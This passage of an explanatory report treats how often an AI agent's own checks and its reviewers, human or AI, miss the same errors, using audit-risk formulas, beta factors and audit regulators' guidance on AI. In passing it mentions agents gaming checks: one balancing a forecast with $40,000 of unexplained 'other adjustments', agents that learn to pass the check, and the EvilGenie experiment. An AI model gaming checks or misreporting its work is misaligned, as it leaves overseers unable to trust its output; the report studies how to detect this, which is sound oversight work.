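The agent's checks and the reviewer both miss 35 of the 300 errors, so the joint miss rate is 0.117 and audit risk is 0.035 instead of 0.015. The shared cause accounts for half of the misses by the agent's checks and 40 percent of the reviewer's, so the beta factors are 0.50 and 0.40. The earlier correlation formula gives an error correlation of about 0.38, close to the average that Kohli measured among his nine judges.

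The model's most important consequence appears when the company hires more reviewers with the same weakness, each of whom misses 25 percent of errors when tested alone:

| Outside reviewers | Audit risk if independent | Audit risk with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.0038 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0.0009 | 0.030 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.030 |

The second reviewer catches about four of the 35 remaining errors, and the third catches fewer than one. All of them miss the 30 errors from the shared cause, so audit risk stays above 0.030 however many such reviewers the company adds. That is twice the risk the simple product gives for a single reviewer.

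A single reviewer without the weakness could do better. If that reviewer's misses are independent of the agent's, audit risk is 0.06 times the reviewer's miss rate, which is below 0.030 whenever the reviewer misses fewer than half of the errors. Someone who misses 45 percent of errors but checks the sales against bank deposits would therefore reduce audit risk more than any number of reviewers who each miss 25 percent and trust the sales file.

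### Applying the beta factor to AI auditors

In their September 2026 proposal for grading audits of AI agents, Ghanem and Al-Bander use this model to estimate what one agent adds when it audits another. Each component that the two agents share, such as a model family, a set of tools or a hosting service, has some probability of causing both to miss a fault. If two shared components have probabilities of 5 and 4 percent and act independently, the combined g is 1 − 0.95 × 0.96, or 8.8 percent. Nobody has yet measured these probabilities for real components.

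A data source can also be a shared component, like the sales file in the running example. Vaughan (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, summarizes an experiment in which two of three agents had to approve an action. When all three relied on the same evidence, three copies of one model approved unsafe actions 97.3 percent of the time, and three different models did so 96.8 percent of the time. Rates this high suggest that the evidence was misleading in nearly every task. The experiment therefore provides little information about how often shared evidence is misleading, but it suggests that using different models does not help when it is.

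Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate the beta factor for models from different developers using Kohli's finding that nine judges were worth about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. If each auditor misses 10 percent of faults, the shared-cause model then gives g = 0.046 and a beta factor of about 0.46. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives a beta factor of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for electronic systems of diverse design.

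The figure of 0.46 doesn't depend much on the details of the calculation. With Kohli's measured correlation of 0.391, it would be 0.42. But the judges were classifying sentences, and auditing an agent may produce more or less overlap. The comparison with electronics is also uneven because, as Eckhardt and Lee note, hardware engineers assume that parts mainly fail by wearing out separately, while software fails because of faults in its design. An engineer would therefore expect a higher beta factor for AI models, even if its exact size is uncertain.

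Ghanem and Al-Bander then choose beta factors for four kinds of auditing agent and calculate how many of the faults missed by the first agent each would catch:

| Auditing agent | Beta factor | Missed faults it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, tools and hosting | 0.90 | 9.9% |
| Different version, some shared tools or hosting | 0.70 | 29.0% |
| Different developer and tools | 0.46 | 50.9% |
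| No shared AI component, plus a fixed rule-based check | 0.05 | 85.9% |

The first row covers a company whose internal audit team uses a second agent of the same model family and reads logs that the provider controls. According to the paper, the team finds and reports only 5.9 percent of the faults it could in principle detect, such as a duplicate invoice with altered payment details.

That figure is calculated from assumed values rather than measured in an audit. Suppose that the first agent has missed 1,000 faults. With the assumed beta factor of 0.90, the second agent misses about 901 of them and catches 99. The paper also assumes a probability of 0.6 that an internal team reports a fault it has found, so the team reports about 59. The calculation leaves out any faults the team's human members would find themselves. When Ghanem and Al-Bander vary the beta factor from 0.80 to 0.95 and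 the reporting probability from 0.4 to 0.8, the result ranges from 2.0 to 15.7 percent. They warn against quoting the result as a detection rate for any real system.

Even that range may be too narrow. In Kohli's panel, models from the same family were hardly more correlated than models from different families. If the beta factor were also 0.46 for an auditor from the same family, the audit would report about 31 percent of the faults. A beta factor near 0.90 is more plausible when the auditor is the same model, as Opus's unchanged verdicts in repeat reviews suggest.

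### Why pairs of reviewers are not enough

Ghanem and Al-Bander's model includes a floor, the share of errors that no number of similar reviewers can catch. Taiko Toeda, who reran their calculations from their published code, objected that the correlation between pairs of reviewers determines only the highest possible floor, and that the true floor could be anywhere from zero to that maximum. His comment is an unpublished draft from October 2026, but Ghanem and Al-Bander describe the objection in their paper and accept it.

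The running example shows why. Suppose that no error defeats every reviewer, but 43 percent of the errors are hard. On the hard errors the agent's checks miss 47 percent and each reviewer misses 58 percent, all independently. Everyone catches the easy errors. The agent's checks still miss 20 percent of all errors, each reviewer still misses 25 percent, and the agent's checks and one reviewer still both miss 11.7 percent. Nobody who tested only that pair could distinguish this case from the one with a shared cause. But the two cases separate as soon as a second reviewer joins:

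| Outside reviewers | Audit risk with a shared cause | Audit risk with hard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.012 |
| 9 | 0.030 | 0.0005 |
| Unlimited | 0.030 | 0 |

A company could tell the cases apart by giving a second reviewer the 35 errors that both the agent's checks and the first reviewer missed. The second reviewer should miss about 31 of them if a shared cause is responsible, and about 20 if the errors are merely hard.

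Let h be the probability that a reviewer misses a particular error. One reviewer's miss rate is the average of h across errors, and the joint miss rate of two similar reviewers is the average of h². Many distributions of h have the same two averages. With a third similar reviewer, the joint miss rate is the average of h³, which depends more on the errors that nearly every reviewer misses.

The shared-cause model produces the highest floor because it treats all errors outside the shared cause as equally hard. The shared cause then has to explain all of the correlation. If the other errors also differ in difficulty, those differences explain some of it, and the floor must be lower. For similar reviewers with miss rate p and joint miss rate J, the limit is:

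highest possible floor = (J − p²) / (1 − 2p + J)

With Ghanem and Al-Bander's values of 0.10 for p and 0.0494 for J, this gives 0.046, the same as their g. Toeda fitted a smooth distribution of difficulty to the same two values. Under that distribution, the share of faults that every reviewer misses is 3.20 percent with three reviewers and 0.94 percent with nine, and it keeps falling toward zero as reviewers are added. Under the shared-cause model, the share is 4.65 percent with three reviewers and 4.64 percent with nine.

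Three reviewers may still be too few to detect a small floor. A third distribution, with a floor of 1 percent, matches the same pairs and gives 3.33 percent for three reviewers. Distinguishing that reliably from 3.20 percent would take tens of thousands of known faults, so a larger panel is the more practical test. Ghanem and Al-Bander now propose planting faults in agents' work and measuring how many get past panels of increasing size.

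Toeda also objected to the independent auditor they had compared their panels with. If an agent and a truly independent auditor each miss 10 percent of faults, 1 percent of faults will be missed by both. No auditor in their own model does this well on faults that fixed rules cannot settle. With an auditing agent from a different developer, the joint miss rate is 4.91 percent. That single auditor still does better than any number of auditors that share the agent's model, because their joint miss rate with the agent cannot fall below 9 percent in the shared-cause model. The advantage could disappear if the true minimum is much lower.

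Kohli's results allow the two explanations to be compared on a real panel of nine judges. If all the correlation among the judges came from a cause that made every one of them err, all nine would have been wrong together on about 155 of the 1,000 items. A smooth distribution of difficulty like the one Toeda used predicts about 46, and the actual number was 51.

This comparison treats the nine judges as interchangeable, which they were not. But under any model, a cause that misled all nine can explain at most the 51 items they all got wrong. Those items make up about 16 percent of an average judge's errors, far below the beta factor of 0.46. Some causes may have misled several judges but not all nine.

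The comparison doesn't show that the judges' similar training was harmless. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, an item is difficult if a large share of the population gets it wrong, whatever the reason, so a gap in knowledge that most but not all models have counts as difficulty. Adding another model might catch an error caused by such a gap, but adding models with the same weakness can't catch an error that falls under the floor.

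## Setting review effort when errors and checks are linked

People deciding how closely to review an agent's work seldom know the error correlation or the floor. Auditors often know just as little about a client's controls, and their standards don't allow them to rely on a control that hasn't been tested. A company can likewise choose not to rely on an agent's checks until someone has measured them.

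### Whether the agent's own checks earn credit

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2301*, the current American standard on responding to assessed risks, auditors set control risk at the maximum when controls are missing or ineffective, or when the auditors lack enough evidence to set it lower. For an agent, control risk is therefore 1 until someone has tested its checks. In the running example, where the audit risk target is 0.015, this rule lowers the permitted detection risk from 0.25 to 0.05.

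To see what this costs, suppose that a material error makes at least 5 percent of the rows in the cash forecast wrong, and that the reviewer checks rows at random and recognizes every wrong one. The chance that n rows include no wrong one is at most 0.95ⁿ, which gives the number of rows to check:

| Control risk | Source of the figure | Permitted detection risk | Rows to check |
|---|---|---|---|
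| 0.20 | Running example | 0.25 | 28 |
| 0.40 | Example with easy and hard tasks | 0.125 | 41 |
| 0.86 | Tests written after seeing faulty code | 0.058 | 56 |
| 1.00 | Cautious rule | 0.05 | 59 |

The cautious rule adds only three rows of reading if the agent's checks miss 86 percent of errors, but doubles the reading if they miss only 20 percent. The rule is therefore too strict when the checks are good. If the true control risk is 0.20 and misses are independent, it lowers audit risk to 0.003, a fifth of the target.

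The inherent risk of 0.30 needs evidence too. A company that has never counted the errors in the agent's drafts would have to enter 1 for both inherent risk and control risk. Detection risk would then have to be 0.015, which means checking 82 rows.

The PCAOB ranks evidence about a control, from weakest to strongest, as asking about the control, watching it operate, inspecting its records and performing it again. Asking is never enough by itself, so an agent's message that its tests passed earns no credit. Rerunning the tests is better, but a test that counts the northern region twice will pass again. To find out whether the tests can catch errors, someone has to run them on work that contains errors.

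A long run of clean reviews doesn't show that an agent's checks work. Under AS 2301, auditors can't infer that a control works from finding no misstatements in their own tests. A reviewer with the same blind spots as the agent would report clean results whether or not the agent's checks worked.

Evidence about a control also goes out of date. Auditors need new evidence after a significant change to a control, and a new version of the model behind an agent is such a change. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator, lists updates that materially alter a tool's performance among the reasons to certify the tool again.

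Sometimes no amount of review can make up for untested checks. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 13*, an earlier version of AS 2301, says that when a company starts, records and reports transactions only electronically, direct testing may not provide enough evidence. Auditors must then test the controls. The same applies to an agent that makes thousands of payments and keeps the only record of them, because a reviewer who reads every line of that record still cannot tell whether it is complete.

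### Measuring the reviewer on errors that reach review

A company can replace the cautious rule with measured figures in four steps:

1. Collect drafts in which the agent made material errors, or plant errors in sound drafts.
2. Run the agent's own tests and self-review on them, and set aside the errors they catch.
3. Mix the remaining flawed drafts with sound ones and give them to the reviewer as ordinary work.
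4. Count the errors that the reviewer misses and the sound drafts that the reviewer rejects.

The result is the conditional detection risk that the chain rule requires. A reviewer who truly misses 5 percent of these errors has a 0.95ⁿ chance of catching all n of them. That chance is 0.051 for 58 errors and 0.048 for 59. So if the reviewer catches 59 out of 59, the company can say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 5 percent. Similarly, under the PCAOB's sampling standard, 60 items with no failures are acceptable support for a rate of 5 percent.

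If the reviewer misses one error, the test needs 93 errors to support the same claim, and if the reviewer misses two, it needs 124. The company should choose the number of errors in advance, because adding errors until the result looks good makes the stated confidence wrong. It should also plan for more than 59, because even a reviewer who misses only 2 percent of errors has about a 30 percent chance of catching all 59.

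In the running example, only 6 percent of the agent's work reaches review with an error, so collecting 59 natural errors takes about 980 pieces of work. Planting errors is quicker. If the agent's checks miss 20 percent of planted errors, the tester needs to plant about 295 to get 59 to the reviewer. The 59 errors must also be different from each other, because 59 copies of the duplicated sales region would show only that the reviewer knows about that problem.

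The second step also measures the agent's checks, which can save a lot of testing. If the checks miss 60 of 300 real errors, control risk is 0.20, or about 0.24 at the top of the 95 percent range. At 0.24, the permitted detection risk is 0.21 instead of 0.05, and catching all of 13 errors is enough to support it.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than the agent's own. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the reviewer missed 25 percent of planted errors but 60 percent of the real errors that reached review. Counting only the planted errors that get past the agent's checks closes part of this gap. If a tester plants one error in each of the 1,000 tasks, 80 in easy tasks and 120 in hard ones get past the checks, and the reviewer misses 90 of these 200, or 45 percent. This figure is still too low because the agent makes more of its own errors in the hard tasks.

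The best test errors are ones the agent made itself. A tester can run the agent several times on tasks with known answers and keep the wrong drafts, as Konstantinou and his coauthors did with faulty programs. Errors that users reported in earlier work are also useful, as long as neither the agent nor the reviewer has seen the corrections.

People who later use the work can also catch errors, but they mainly notice the ones that hurt them. If a cash forecast is too high, the company runs short of money and someone investigates, whereas if it is too low, the company may borrow more than it needs and never ask why. The number of complaints is therefore only a lower limit on the number of errors that got through.

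A random sample of accepted work gives a fairer count. If someone thoroughly rechecks 199 accepted pieces and finds no material errors, then less than 1.5 percent of accepted work is wrong, with 95 percent confidence. If the error rate were 1.5 percent, a sample of that size would contain no errors only about one time in twenty. The recheck tests the agent, its checks and the reviewer together, without assuming independence. But it takes a lot of work, and it must use better evidence than the original review did.

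The reviewer's routine findings can also show that the plan was wrong. The PCAOB tells auditors to revise their risk assessments when a sample contains more misstatements than they would expect from those assessments. In the running example, the plan implies that the reviewer will catch about 45 errors in 1,000 pieces. If the reviewer catches 90, inherent risk times control risk is at least 0.09 rather than the planned 0.06, and the permitted detection risk falls to 0.17 or less.

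### Reading an error without recognizing it

The row counts above assume that the reviewer recognizes every wrong row. In auditing, sampling risk is the risk that a sample happens to contain no sign of the error. Nonsampling risk covers everything else that can go wrong, such as choosing an unsuitable test or failing to recognize an error in the sample.

The formula for planning samples leaves out nonsampling risk, which is assumed to be negligible in a footnote to the appendix of AS 2315 "based on the level of quality controls in effect". According to an earlier PCAOB text, this footnote was amended in 1983, and the assumption remains in the current standard. It may be reasonable for an experienced auditor comparing invoices with a ledger, but not for the AI reviewers in Shen and colleagues' experiment. They accepted about half of the wrong patches despite having access to all of the code,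 so these errors did not come from sampling.

If s is the sampling risk and w is the chance that the reviewer fails to recognize an error in the sample, then:

DR = s + (1 − s)w

With w at 0.10, more reading soon stops helping:

| Rows read | Sampling risk | Detection risk |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 59 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| All | 0 | 0.10 |

A reviewer who reads everything still has a detection risk of 0.10. Under the cautious rule, audit risk would be 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03, twice the target. To lower detection risk to 0.05, the company needs another check that catches at least half of the errors this reviewer doesn't recognize.

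The table assumes that a reviewer who fails to recognize an error in one row will fail in every row. This is right for a misunderstanding, such as not knowing that the tax rate has changed, which reading more rows will not fix. However, a reviewer who misses an error through inattention may notice it in another row, so reading more rows lowers the detection risk. If the reviewer overlooks each wrong row independently 10 percent of the time, 66 rows are enough for a detection risk of 0.05.

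More review effort also cannot fix a test that uses the wrong records. The PCAOB notes that auditors cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To find purchases that a company failed to record, they can start from later cash payments and trace them back to the accounts. Similarly, a reviewer who suspects that a forecast leaves out some suppliers should start from the bank's list of payments and look for each supplier in the workbook, since reading more of the workbook won't reveal who is missing from it.

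An AI reviewer that reads everything can still be better than a person who reads a sample. The FRC accepts a higher risk of deficient output from an AI tool if the expected audit risk is lower than with the alternatives. A person who recognizes every wrong row but reads only 28 rows has a detection risk of 0.24. An AI reviewer that reads all the rows and fails to recognize 10 percent of errors has a detection risk of 0.10. But the 10 percent must be measured on errors that got past the agent's checks. If the AI reviewer accepts about half of those errors, as in Shen and colleagues' experiment, the person who reads 28 rows has the lower detection risk.

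### Ways to weaken the link

Each remedy below removes only some of the ways an agent's error can get past a check.

| Remedy | What it removes | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written from the specification before the code | Tests that copy the code's mistakes | Misread tasks, missing knowledge, faulty data | A clear specification |
| Fresh session | Influence of the earlier conversation | Gaps and habits from training | One more run |
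| Another model family | Some gaps and habits from training | Mistakes common to most models, faulty data | Use of a second model |
| Fixed rules that the agent cannot edit | Dependence on a model's judgment | Errors that nobody wrote a rule for | Writing and updating the rules |
| Outside records | Dependence on the agent's data | Errors that the records cannot reveal | Access and matching |
| A person who redoes part of the work unaided | Dependence on the agent's reading and summary | Errors in the rest of the work | Skilled time |

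Writing tests from the specification is a good default because it takes little extra work. But such tests still missed three-quarters of the faults, so using them doesn't justify reducing review by much.

The evidence for a fresh session is weaker. The FRC thinks a model can provide "meaningful review" of its own output if its instructions give it different priorities, but offers no miss rates to support this. Repeat reviews by Opus at the same setting changed no verdicts. Different instructions might do better, but a company should measure this before relying on it.

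The FRC also recommends using different models, because their capabilities and biases differ. Cross-model checking helps, but the gains soon shrink as more models are added. One model from another developer may be worth paying for, but a panel of nine is unlikely to be worth nine times as much as one.

Fixed rules take little effort to run once someone has written them. The FRC's examples include requiring a tool's output to fall within a plausible range, cite its sources or be numerically consistent. A rule that each sales region may appear only once would catch the duplicated northern region every time. An agent can still satisfy a rule dishonestly, as with the $40,000 of "other adjustments", so the rules should also cover unexplained balancing entries.

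The value of outside records depends on how many errors come from faulty data. In the earlier shared-cause example, 35 errors got past the agent's checks and the reviewer, and 30 of these came from the sales file. Another similar reviewer would catch only about four more, because the errors from the file set a floor on audit risk. If comparing sales with bank deposits catches 90 percent of the errors from the file, it catches 27 and reduces audit risk from 0.035 to 0.008. If each method takes half an hour for each of the 1,000 pieces, the extra reviewer takes about 120 hours per error caught, and the bank comparison takes about 19.

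Redoing part of the work reduces audit risk more when that part contains the hard tasks. Suppose that in the example with easy and hard tasks, a specialist redoes a fifth of the tasks after the ordinary review and catches 90 percent of the remaining errors in those tasks. Audit risk falls from 0.072 to 0.059 if the specialist picks the tasks at random, but to about 0.009 if the specialist redoes the hard fifth. Choosing the hard tasks requires knowing which they are, and the agent's own confidence may be a poor guide. A small random selection is still useful for finding tasks that nobody expected to be hard.

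The specialist should also finish their own work before reading the agent's answer. In one of the FRC's worked examples, an AI tool summarizes board minutes, and auditors must read the minutes themselves to check that the summary is complete and accurate. The hypothetical firm considers a more complex tool that might need less review, but decides that current models may not be consistent enough. The summary tool saves little reading, but it directs auditors to the most relevant passages and may flag something they missed.

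None of these remedies fully addresses an agent that has learned to pass the check. Auditors face the same problem with managers who know what the auditor will test. The PCAOB therefore has auditors make some testing unpredictable, for example by examining items they would normally skip or arriving unannounced. A company can likewise vary its tests and keep some hidden from the agent. In the EvilGenie experiment, hidden tests added little to what an AI judge caught, so the company should also read the records of what the agent did.

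### Audit regulators on AI evidence

According to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the British guidance is the first from any audit regulator on generative and agentic AI in audits. It covers tools that auditors use, not evidence that a client's AI produces, and it links the amount of human review to test results. If a tool consistently produces good output in testing and staff know how to use it, lighter review may be appropriate. If staff write their own instructions for the tool, central testing is less informative and more extensive review may be needed. The FRC leaves the amount of review to professional judgment.

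The FRC's guidance gives an example of linked failures in which an auditor asks an AI tool to evaluate a client's controls one at a time and then combine the results, but doesn't ask it to look for weaknesses that several controls share. The FRC warns that the overall evaluation may overstate how effective the controls are. Multiplying separately measured miss rates is the same mistake, because it also ignores shared weaknesses.

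In another of its examples, an AI tool scores contracts for risk, and auditors test those above a threshold. Nobody checks each contract's score, but auditors watch for signs of a systematic problem with the tool. If the client used a similar model to prepare its revenue figures, the tool may give low scores to the same contracts that the client's model misread, leaving them untested. Testing a few low-scoring contracts at random would help reveal this. AS 2301 already directs auditors who select specific items to consider whether the remaining ones could contain a material misstatement.

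American guidance also covers the client's use of AI, but it is incomplete. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a practice aid that advises auditors to find out early how much a company relies on AI in its financial reporting. When auditors use AI themselves, they remain responsible for supervision, review and conclusions. The AICPA has yet to add detailed guidance on evaluating audit evidence when a company uses AI, which is the part most relevant to an agent's own tests. Hood (2026) reports in *PCAOB's Logothetis* that the PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, thinks AI can do only part of an auditor's job.

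The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the auditing standards that many countries use, published the first of four guides on AI tools in November 2026. *IAASB issues initial guidance on AI tools in audit quality management* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the first guide covers definitions, responsibilities and risk factors, and that the four guides add no new requirements. The guide on using and overseeing the tools during an audit is planned for April or May 2027, according to the IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance*.

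Changes to the international standards themselves may matter more. In August 2026 the IAASB (2026) proposed revisions to its standards on audit evidence, analytical procedures and responses to risk. The proposals include a revised definition of audit evidence for what the board calls "today's digital environment". The board is accepting comments until December 15, 2026, so auditors do not have to follow the revisions yet.
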